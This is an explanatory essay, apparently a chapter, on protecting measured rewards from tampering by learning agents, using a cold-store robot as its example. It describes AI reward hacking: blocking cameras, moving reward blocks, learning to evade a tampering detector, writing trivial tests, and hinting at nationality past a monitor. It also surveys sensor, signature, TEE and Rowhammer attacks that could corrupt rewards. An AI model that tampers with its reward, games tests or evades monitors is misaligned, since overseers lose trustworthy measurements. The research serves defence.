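*SenTrojan* (2026) describes hidden analog circuits that an attacker could add to a sensor somewhere in its supply chain. One kind changes the sensor's output when it receives a specially shaped physical signal. Another has no separate trigger, because the attacker adjusts the sensor's existing components so that they respond to the signal themselves. This attack costs far more than one using a loudspeaker, but it also works on sensors that resist the known attacks from outside, and the false output can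 persist. *Provably safe systems* (2023), an AI safety proposal that calls for readings backed by signatures and checkable proofs, recommends protecting the manufacturing process for similar reasons.

According to *Sensor Security* (2022), sensors are vulnerable mainly because the physical signal reaches them unencrypted. It proposes scrambling the signal on its way in and unscrambling it inside the sensor. That could work for an electric current in a cable, but not for a sensor measuring the air in a cold store. Radar and ultrasonic rangefinders, which send out a pulse and measure the echo, can instead vary the pulse unpredictably and check that the echo varies with it. This can expose a fake echo because an attacker's equipment needs time to react to each change.

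*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) proposes this kind of check, but assumes that nobody has altered the thing being measured. It argues that changing the whole environment around a radar would be impractical, and that for a heart monitor, "the heart cannot (we hope) be modified". The 2019 survey makes the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable when the attacker is a stranger targeting a parked car, but not when it is a robot whose job is to change the air that the thermometer measures. Most research on sensor deception therefore doesn't cover putting ice on the thermometer's bulb.

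### Signed readings

Signatures protect a reading after the sensor has produced it. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (Vilesov, Tian and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works for cameras, and a thermometer could use the same method. The manufacturer gives the device a private key and registers the matching public key with a certificate authority, which vouches for the owner of a key. For each reading, the device computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the data changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The receiver uses the public key to recover the hash from the signature, compares it with a hash of the data that arrived, and checks that the key is on the authority's trust list.

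If the cold store had such a thermometer, a robot that sent a false reading over the cable could not sign it validly, and the reward program could return 0. The robot could still record Monday's signed reading of 3 °C and resend it on Tuesday. To prevent this, the reward computer can send the thermometer a new random number each minute and accept only a reading signed together with that number.

A device's internal clock is a weaker guarantee. Canon warns that its cameras timestamp signed photographs using their internal clock, which may be wrong. C2PA, the industry standard that the big camera makers follow, also allows a separate timestamp from a trusted service. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that an attacker can replace this separate timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.

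An unprotected wire between the sensing element and the signing chip is another gap, because a robot could put a false voltage on it and the chip would sign the resulting reading. *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication* (2020) calls this problem "sensor-crypto separation" and, as a remedy, tests recognising commercial temperature sensors by their individual electrical characteristics. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a protected path from a camera's sensor to the place where it signs the picture.

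### The Nikon certificates

Nikon encountered problems in that gap in 2025. On 27 August it released firmware for its Z6 III camera with an authenticity service aimed at media organisations and others who need a high level of trustworthiness. The company confirmed a fault on 4 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode let it sign an image from a camera without a certificate. Within weeks he had it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated image, not a photograph of it.

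The cryptography worked, but the Nikon camera's firmware failed because it treated data from elsewhere as data from the camera's own sensor. Horshack carried out the attack with two camera bodies and some skill with file formats, without Nikon's keys or help.

Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. But the usual checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they rejected Horshack's forgeries only if someone turned that check on. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. They found that Adobe's tool still accepted one of the forgeries in 2026, while another approved tool rejected it without mentioning the revocation. If the reward program in the cold store had the same default, the robot could keep earning reward with a compromised key after the owner had cancelled that key.

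Golaszewski and colleagues found two further faults. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location out of the signed part of the file for privacy, so they could change the location and the file would still pass the check. If a reward depended on such a check, an AI could be rewarded for a false reading. An AI could also be denied reward for a true reading, because an unchanged image from a pilot project in Arizona passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, after a certificate had expired.

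### What a valid signature leaves open

All of these faults can be fixed. But even if every key were safe and every tool worked, a signature could prove only that the sensor produced the reading, not that the scene in front of it was genuine. Vilesov and colleagues demonstrated this by displaying a synthetic image and photographing it with an app that follows the C2PA standard. The photograph passed verification. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes the same point about the limits of checking signatures.

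Camera makers have started to run limited checks on the scene being photographed. In December 2026 Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers. According to Mynavi News' *ソニー、写真が実際にカメラで撮影されたことを証明する「Camera Verify」。個人でも利用可能に* (2026), the camera records depth information as it takes the picture, so the service can tell a solid object from a screen or a print. The service doesn't guarantee that the content is factual, because a staged scene, such as an actor posing in a police uniform, also has real depth.

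Vilesov and colleagues expect that an attacker could also defeat a simple depth check, using something like a virtual-reality headset for the camera. They suggest measuring further properties of light that are hard to imitate, such as polarisation. Each added measurement makes the camera more expensive, so they treat the design as a trade-off between the cost of the sensors and the difficulty of fooling them. The owner of the cold store could make the same trade-off by adding a humidity sensor and a camera that watches the bulb. Ice would then produce a suspicious combination of readings, but the robot might still get away with stacking cold pallets nearby, because everything about that scene is normal.

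### Attestation and protected processors

Even when a sensor reading is true, the reward program must process it correctly on a computer that the agent may be able to reach. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that protects a program from whoever controls the rest of the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host software never holds, and detects attempts to alter that memory from outside.

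Attestation lets somebody elsewhere check what is running inside. As the virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the same chip goes through its initial memory one page at a time and updates a hash:

*d*ₙ = *H*(*d*ₙ₋₁, *H*(pageₙ), addressₙ, typeₙ, permissionsₙ)

Here *H* is the hash function and *dₙ* is the running result after page *n*. Each result is computed from the previous one, so changing a single byte or the order in which the pages are loaded changes the final value. The security processor puts the final value in a report, adds 64 bytes that the program supplies, and signs the report with a key derived from secrets in that particular chip.

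In the cold store, the robot's training computer could demand such a report before it accepts any rewards. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a standard for such exchanges, separates the device that makes claims about itself from the verifier that appraises them and the party that relies on the result. Asad and colleagues divide the verifier's work into six steps:

1. Receive the report.
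2. Read off which chip and firmware it came from.
3. Fetch the matching certificates from AMD.
4. Check that they lead back to AMD's root key and that AMD hasn't revoked them.
5. Check the signature on the report.
6. Compare the hash and the security settings with the expected ones.

If the verifier sent a random number beforehand and finds it in the 64 bytes, it also knows that the report is new.

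If the robot had changed the 4 to a 40 in the program file before the machine started, the hash would not match and the training computer would reject the rewards. But the hash covers only what the machine loads at launch. If the limit is in a settings file that the program reads later, the robot can edit it and the hash will still match. A badly chosen limit would also pass, because the hash only identifies the program. And the TEE can't verify data from outside devices, which pass through host software first, so the thermometer needs to sign its readings as well.

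### TEE.fail

AMD's design assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) showed that the equipment for such an attack can cost under $1,000, where earlier work had put it at about $170,000. They used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons to build a device that sits between a server's memory and its slot and lets them watch the encrypted traffic.

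The researchers didn't need to break the cipher, because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. By watching an Intel server sign something, they worked out the key its attestations rely on, even though Intel's own checks rated the machine as fully trusted. With that key they could sign a report for any program running on any machine, even with no protection. They used related methods to extract signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

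The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes for the attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at a company that builds on TEEs, gives about fifteen. The engineer's article also gives under 45 minutes for WireTap, a similar attack on older memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a third attack from 2025, Battering RAM, which makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory.

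AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. *TEE Anchor* says a fix would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. The main defence is therefore the physical security of the building. The big cloud companies have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, but the computer in a cold store may be protected only by a cupboard door that a robot with an arm could open.

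Some attacks on TEEs don't need physical access. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from an earlier generation of AMD chips by chaining firmware flaws, and that this secret was enough to forge attestation reports. The first flaw in that chain now has a patch.

The engineer's account of TEEs also suggests a way to make a reward program more robust. If several operators run the same program and compare results, one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy. Secrets become less safe as more operators hold them, but for a reward program, correct results matter more than secrecy. The owner could run the program in three buildings and stop training whenever the outputs differ. This would not detect that someone had iced the thermometer, because all three copies would use the same false reading.

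### Changing memory without touching it

One danger to a stored reward is rollback, in which an attacker restores an old copy of the data. Many computers guard against this with a hardware counter that can only go up. *Hello Again* (2026) reports flaws both in one manufacturer's counter chips and in the ways Intel and AMD use such chips. The attacker has to attach a custom circuit board to the computer, so this too is a physical attack.

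Rowhammer is more relevant to an agent that exists only as software. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row of cells rapidly can drain charge from the next row until a bit flips. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to write. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most machine learning. Using ordinary user-level code on an NVIDIA A6000, they produced eight bit flips across four memory banks.

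Eight bit flips can do a lot of damage. Many models store their weights as 16-bit numbers, in which five bits set the scale. Flipping the highest of the five can multiply a number by 65,536, turning a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. In Lin and colleagues' tests on five image-recognition models, a single flip reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%. In the same format, that flip would turn a stored reward of 0 into 2, twice the largest reward the cold store's program gives.

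These tests ran with error correction switched off. NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence. It stores extra bits so that it can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. About a year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) defeated this defence in *GPUThor* with a more intense form of the attack, which caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of GPU, up to 23,500 times as many as the first version. At that rate, some blocks get two or three wrong bits at once, more than the memory can repair.

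With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one stopped the GPU until somebody reset it. But the attacker's program could still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds between detection and shutdown. The researchers showed that an attacker could use this delay to take control of the whole system.

The attacker only needs to run code on the same GPU as the data. A robot that can only choose between the compressor, the doors and its arm can't do that, but a coding agent that writes and runs GPU programs can if the rewards are in the same memory. The obvious precaution is to keep the rewards on a separate machine.

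### One-way links and seals

A separate machine still needs a connection to the rest of the system. A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other, so no software on either side can send data back. The owner could put one diode between the thermometer and the reward computer and another between the reward computer and the robot. The robot would receive its reward but have no network route to the program that calculates it.

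This arrangement suits measured rewards well. The reward program needs a temperature reading and nothing from the robot, so it still works with the return path closed, whereas a person who rates the robot's plans needs that path to receive them. But the owner has to walk over to the isolated computer whenever she wants to change the limit.

A tamper-evident seal is meant to show that somebody has opened a casing, not to prevent it. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated more than 200 kinds of seal, typically within minutes and with cheap tools. Even a perfect seal helps only when somebody inspects it, and training continues between inspections. If the owner inspects the thermometer once a week, the robot may have learned from up to 10,080 false rewards before she finds the broken seal. To undo that training, she would need a copy of the robot saved at the previous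 inspection.

### What an agent would need to repeat these attacks

Most of these attackers were people with hands, money and time. They could buy the same device, practise on it and discard the ones they broke. AI agents have also broken into real systems, but by way of networks, and many of the attacks above require something that software doesn't have at the start:

| Target | Link that failed | What an agent would first have to get |
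|---|---|---|
| Incubator thermometer | Sensor | A source of radio interference within about two metres |
| Nikon camera | Path from sensor to signature | A certified camera and a way to load files into it |
| Server attestation | Check on the reward program | Control of the operating system, and an arm or a helper to open the server |
| GPU memory | Stored value | Permission to run its own code on the same GPU |

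Researchers also publish the attacks that work and seldom mention the ones that fail, so the record gives an idea of how cheap a successful attack can be, but not of how many thermometers or servers would withstand an attack. In some ways, though, a learning agent is better placed than a human attacker. Horshack had to get past one particular camera, while an agent can exploit whichever link is weakest and may get millions of attempts.

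### Volkswagen's emissions software

Unlike the outsiders in the earlier cases, Volkswagen was itself being measured, and it did not tamper with the instruments. American regulators tested diesel cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, software in the cars recognised the test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the full emission controls during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

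The laboratory's analysers were accurate, and a signature on their readings would have been valid. The test failed because the car could detect that it was being tested.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions, though they weren't looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned them to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable analysers. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesels for the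 next model year, it admitted that the software was designed to cheat the tests. By then the software was in about 482,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide, and the first of them had been on the road for about six years.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but a learning agent could acquire the same behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose the thermometer in the cold store sends a reading only once an hour to save its battery. Training would reward the robot for running the compressor in the ten minutes before each reading, regardless of what it did in the other fifty.

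The on-road tests worked because the cars couldn't recognise them, and the owner can make her checks equally hard to recognise. If the robot lets the store get too warm a tenth of the time and she takes 22 readings at times it can't predict, she has about a 90% chance of catching it at least once. If the robot can see her coming with the probe, she could take a thousand readings and find the food cold every time.

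## Experiments with simulated agents that can reach their own reward signal

Researchers use simulations to test whether a learning program would discover by trial and error how to cheat a test, as Volkswagen's engineers did deliberately. They train an agent in a simulated world where it can reach part of its reward process, and observe what it does. Because the simulation records the true state of the world, they can compare the reward the agent received with the reward it deserved.

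### A bucket, a switch and a gripper

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds from DeepMind, introduced the tomato garden in which Opryshko and colleagues later tested their filter. The garden was based on a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord. The agent earns reward for every plant that looks watered. One square of the grid is a "bucket" that hides the dry plants, so every plant looks watered while the agent stands there. Using the bucket is input tampering, because it doesn't alter the plants or the reward program. A second score, which the agent never receives, counts the plants that really have water.

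*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the same garden to test language models.

AIXIjs, a browser demonstration by John Aslanides, lets simplified versions of AIXI tamper with their reward in a similar way. In one of its mazes, one square acts as a delusion box that changes every later reward the agent receives to the highest number the program allows.

The programmers of both worlds put the trick there for the agent to find, but in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind came across one they hadn't planned. They were training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with rewards based on people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The camera worked properly, and the people honestly judged what they saw. The researchers then added thick lines to the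 scene to make depth easier to judge.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is designed to make tampering follow from the ordinary physics of a simulated world rather than from a special rule in a game. In a 3D environment where an agent picks up apples, it replaces the channel that normally delivers the reward with a "register", a pair of blocks on the floor. The reward is the distance between the blocks along one axis.

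A program records each reward as the distance between two blocks, which it sets by moving the offset block relative to the base block. The learning algorithm reads the distance a moment later. In between, the agent can push, carry or throw either block.

Suppose the base block stands at position 0 and the agent has collected an apple worth 1. The program puts the offset block at position 1. If the agent knocks it to 13, the algorithm reads a reward of 13, but the next write puts the block back. Moving the base block has a lasting effect, because the program places the offset block relative to where the base block originally stood. If the agent has dragged the base block to −12, the next apple still puts the offset block at 1, so the reading is 1 − (−12) = 13, and every later reward is also 12 too high.

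The blocks stand for any feedback that an agent could influence. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, an AI runs a trading firm and earns reward for net profit. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, and the AI finds small changes to the profit calculation that overstate their value. The owners could check by selling everything, and might discover that assets listed at $1 million sell for $10. But selling everything is expensive, so they may lose a lot before they find out.

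The formal model behind REALab extends the corrupt-reward process of Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent, in state *s*, takes an action *a* and submits a query *k*.
2. The supervisor answers the query with true feedback *d* = *δ*(*s*, *k*).
3. The world moves to a new state *s*′.
4. The agent receives *d̃* = *c*(*s*′, *k*, *d*), where *c* is the corruption function.

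In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is the action the agent takes and the answer is its reward. The model also contains a true reward, which measures how well the agent did the task. The designer knows this reward function but can't give the agent secure access to its output. She can choose what feedback to ask for, such as a reward, a demonstration or an opinion about an action the agent hasn't taken. Kumar and colleagues point out that the earlier gridworlds left this choice to the environment. They find it unclear how an agent trained to maximise one reward function should learn to maximise a different one.

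REALab measures tampering as the difference between the value the program wrote and the value the agent read. This difference doesn't show why a block moved, since an agent may walk into one while exploring. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to separate active tampering from carelessness, so they recommend comparing both the corruption and the agent's task performance with a baseline agent's.

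### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used REALab to test a training method that doesn't need a secure channel. The method replaces reward with approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, given its later consequences. The agent only has to prefer the action with the highest score at each step, without adding up future rewards.

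Some experiments also decouple the score from the agent's behaviour. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

Suppose the owner of the cold store scores the robot's actions over a line that the robot can reach. She gives honest work 1 and tampering −1, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score is on the line at that moment. There are four possible cases:

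| What the robot does | Score received if it asks about work | Score received if it asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | −1 |
| Tampers | 11 | 9 |

An ordinary learner always gets feedback on the action it takes, so it receives only the 1 for working and the 9 for tampering, and it learns to tamper although the owner disapproves. The decoupled learner gets feedback in all four cases. If it tampers 30% of the time, the feedback averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 11 = 4 for work and 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 9 = 2 for tampering. If it tampers 90% of the time, the averages are 10 and 8. The average for work is 2 higher however often the robot tampers, so training pushes it towards work.

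This can succeed even if the owner doesn't recognise the tampering. If she took the robot's strange arm movements for harmless fidgeting and scored them 0, work would still score higher by 1.

The proof for the simpler version of the method takes only a few lines. That version uses policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. Each update equals the score received multiplied by ∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*), the direction in which to change the policy's settings to make the queried action *k* more likely. The score is the supervisor's approval *δ*(*s*, *k*) plus the corruption *c*, so the average update is

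E[(*δ* + *c*) ∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*)] = E[*δ* ∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*)]

The last term splits into a product because *c* depends on the action the robot took, and the robot chose its query independently of that action. The second factor is 0 because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. The corruption therefore drops out, leaving the average update the robot would have received over a secure line.

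This assumes that tampering shifts the answers to all queries by the same amount. Some restriction is necessary because the no-free-lunch theorem rules out learning under arbitrary corruption, but Uesato and colleagues think theirs is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action can raise the score only for queries about that action, which they call self-aggrandising.

In the cold store, suppose tampering adds 10 to questions about tampering and nothing to questions about work. Questions about work then always bring 1. If the robot tampers with probability *p*, questions about tampering bring −1 + 10*p* on average, which exceeds 1 when *p* is above 0.2. A robot that seldom tampers at first would still learn to work, but one that already tampers a quarter of the time would learn to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee would hold if self-aggrandising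 actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

The second version of the method can also lose the benefit of decoupling. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value while the policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the robot both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Questions about tampering then tend to coincide with inflated scores, even though the robot draws each question independently. The remedy is to give more weight to answers about actions the robot rarely asks about.

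Uesato and colleagues tested this correction in a toy world with two actions. With the correction, the agent's estimates favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. Without the correction, this happened in 15 runs, and it never happened with an agent that learned from approval without decoupling.

### What the agents did in REALab

In the main test, a large room contained small apples worth 1 each. The agent could stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the written and observed values ever differed by more than 10.

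| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward learning over a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent sought out the blocks and left most of the apples. The agent with a secure channel gained nothing from moving blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough baseline for how often an agent disturbs them without an incentive. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate and lost about 7% of the return.

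The plain approval agents showed much of the improvement without decoupling. They collected apples as intended until their route took them close to a block, then threw it or carried it around. Because they learned only from the score for the current step, they had no incentive to travel to a block to tamper later. Decoupling removed most of the opportunistic tampering that remained. It made no visible difference on a second task, where the standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes and all the approval agents in 1% to 3%. For that task, however, the researchers had trained the simulated supervisor to mark down tampering.

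For most agents, the results are averages of only two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for standard reward learning, where they varied by 20 points over three runs. A separate test used 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. An agent succeeded if it earned at least four-fifths of what the supervisor's own policy earned. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in all of the worlds and plain approval in 35%. A good result was likely because the simulated corruption in those worlds fitted the theorem's assumption.

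The supervisor was also simulated, by a neural network that had already learned the task over a secure channel. It could score any action instantly throughout roughly 100 million steps, which no person could do. A person would also find the questions harder than usual, because she would have to judge actions that the agent didn't take and whose results she would never see.

The robot couldn't get answers to such questions from a thermometer, which measures only the air temperature that results from what the robot did. A person or a model has to predict how an action the robot only asked about would have turned out, which is the kind of prejudgement that Silver and Sutton object to.

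### A detector that worked until an agent trained against it

Uesato and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of detecting tampering and penalising the agent for it. They trained a neural network to recognise tampering, using labelled recordings of agents that tampered and agents that didn't. When they tested the network on a standard agent that had played no part in its training, it detected every episode of tampering.

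The next experiment included the detector in the reward. The agent lost reward in proportion to the predicted probability that it was tampering, and the episode ended if that probability went above 50%. After training under these rules, a new agent tampered in 84% of episodes, with an average true return of 1.2. In 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. The standard agent had carried one block straight to its destination, but the new agent spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time.

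The detector scored perfectly on an agent that had never gained anything by avoiding it. Once the detector was part of the reward, any movement it missed earned a high reward, and training reinforced such movements. If the owner of the cold store deducts reward whenever a camera detects ice on the thermometer, she should expect the robot to find cold objects that don't look like ice.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. The owner could keep the camera's result out of the reward and refuse to use a robot that fails the check. This protection would weaken if she kept retraining the robot until one version passed, because she would then be selecting for robots whose tampering the camera misses. Uesato and colleagues also recommend combining penalties with a training method that doesn't reward tampering, so that undetected tampering brings the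 agent no benefit.

### Blocking a camera

The plain approval agents in REALab took no trouble to set up future tampering. *MONA*, from Google DeepMind, builds a training method on the same effect. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training favours the action that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Ordinary training would use the sum of all the rewards that actually follow. Under MONA, those later rewards don't affect how the agent learns to choose the earlier action. A sensor can still supply *r*ᴵ, but any foresight must come from the overseer.

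Camera Dropbox, the test with a sensor, is a small world based on one that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes. One corner has a hole, and a camera looks along the edge of the grid towards it. The designers want the agent to push only one box into the hole, and the camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes into the hole.

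Each box earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, with a limit of 50 steps. An agent that used all 50 steps would lose only 0.50, so getting the second box always increases its total reward. To simulate an overseer, the researchers worked out the best play under a corrected reward, which gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for any further box. They used the long-term value of each position under that play as the overseer's approval.

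Agents with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera, but the fully short-sighted MONA agent didn't. The team repeated the comparison with neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, those rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

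An agent might avoid the hack only because it never tries it. To rule out this explanation, the DeepMind team started one set of runs from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behaviour. Pushing a box in front of the camera incurs an immediate penalty of 0.01, and the overseer doesn't regard it as progress, so nothing in the training signal reinforces it.

The researchers also varied the planning horizon and added errors to the overseer's estimates. With worse estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In another version, the boxes were partly transparent, so the agent needed two or three of them to block the camera. Because this hack took longer, a wider range of horizons was safe. A designer who doesn't know the shortest way to tamper with a real sensor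 can't tell which horizons are safe.

### What MONA costs and where it fails

MONA agents earn less of the reward that designers measure, almost by definition, but this isn't always a loss. In a second experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. After ordinary training, when asked to sort a list, it would write the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and then return the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did much better on tests the researchers had kept back.

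MONA's main drawback is that it can miss good strategies that make no sense to the overseer. The DeepMind team's example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have learned it. Silver and Sutton make much the same complaint about human ratings. In January 2025, the team advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

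A third test showed that the approval must also be independent of what actually happens afterwards. A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the summary alone. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model exceeded this under ordinary training because it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor didn't detect.

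MONA kept the model from hinting at nationality in its summaries when approval came from a rater's opinion of each summary. The researchers then had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval. The hints came back because summaries that hinted at nationality led to better results.

This is a serious restriction for measured rewards. Suppose the owner of the cold store approves or rejects an arm movement by checking the temperature log an hour later. Ice on the bulb produces a good log, so she approves the movement that put it there. If she judges the movement in advance, by whether it ought to help the food, she has no reason to approve putting ice on the bulb. *MONA* describes several ways to construct approval, and the one that uses the full real outcome is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

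MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step. The robot in an earlier example needed twenty minutes to fit a device that puts a false voltage on the thermometer cable. If each step lasts a minute, the later false rewards don't reinforce the work of fitting it. But if somebody has left such a device in place, switching it on produces a false reward within the same step. So does a single high-level command that amounts to "pack ice around the bulb", if the robot's controls include one. The designer has to keep steps short enough to judge each one, and the agent can still learn to fool an overseer who can be deceived about a single step.

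Heath, an independent researcher, tested an imperfect overseer. He replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with the difference between two learned models' predictions, one for the chance of intended behaviour and the other for the chance of hacking. In his best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

He attributes this to too little training. The run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. It is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, since an agent that mostly fails to push one box into a hole is unlikely to push in two.

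### Tampering that the designers provided

The tampering rates in these experiments depend on the researchers' choices. In several REALab experiments, agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering when the blocks were too far from the apples, so Kumar and colleagues adjusted the distance. The 78% for the standard agent shows that reward learning will reinforce tampering once the agent discovers it, but it isn't an estimate of how often a robot would tamper with a real thermometer.

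REALab's designers also chose what kinds of tampering were possible. Moving a base block adds a fixed amount to every later score, which is close to the corruption that the decoupled approval theorem allows. An agent can't use the blocks to permanently raise the score of one particular action, and it can't alter its own program. Uesato and colleagues note that REALab doesn't fully satisfy their assumption, so the experiments go slightly beyond the theorem. However, they don't test decoupled approval against the self-aggrandising actions most likely to defeat it.

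Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test". If a method fails there, developers should be very wary of using it where real tampering is possible, but a method that passes may still fail elsewhere. One reason is that a REALab agent can collect every apple without touching a block. A robot in a cold store, by contrast, has to change the air around the thermometer to do its job, so it is much more likely to stumble on ways to change the reading.

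REALab's standard agent started training with no information about blocks or rewards, so it had to move a block by chance before training could reinforce the behaviour. A language model's training data includes text about thermometers, reward programs and people who cheat on tests, so the model might identify tampering as an option without first doing it by chance.

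## Experiments on detecting false sensor readings from a model's internal state

A model that can plan how to falsify a reading must contain some information about what the false reading hides. If a robot predicts that ice on the bulb will make the thermometer read 3 °C while the compressor is off, something in its calculations must distinguish this case from one in which the food is cold. A designer could try to extract this information by training the model to answer a direct question about the food. Hibbard's belief-based rewards need the same information, but Hibbard assumes that designers can already find it in the model.

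Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault to explain the difficulty. An AI operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and a camera shows the room. The AI's predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts the video that would follow. The AI searches for actions whose forecast video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. The search may therefore choose actions that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

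Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for facts that the predictor relies on but the video doesn't show. To extract these facts, they consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

### Two reporters that fit the same data

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. For example, they could let a weaker AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. The owner of the cold store could spend thirty nights checking the pallets with a probe and train a reporter on what she found. She would hope that the reporter kept giving true answers on nights when she wasn't there.

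At least two reporters would pass this training. One, the "direct translator", finds the variables in the predictor's model that correspond to the food's temperature and puts them into words. The other, the "human simulator", predicts what a person would conclude from the robot's actions and the thermometer log. Their answers are identical on the thirty training nights, so training doesn't favour either. If the robot later ices the bulb in a way the owner wouldn't recognise, the translator will report that the food is warm, while the simulator will report that it is cold. A robot that chose its plans using the simulator's answers would again gain by fooling her. Any mistakes in her training answers would favour the simulator, because it can reproduce them and the translator can't.

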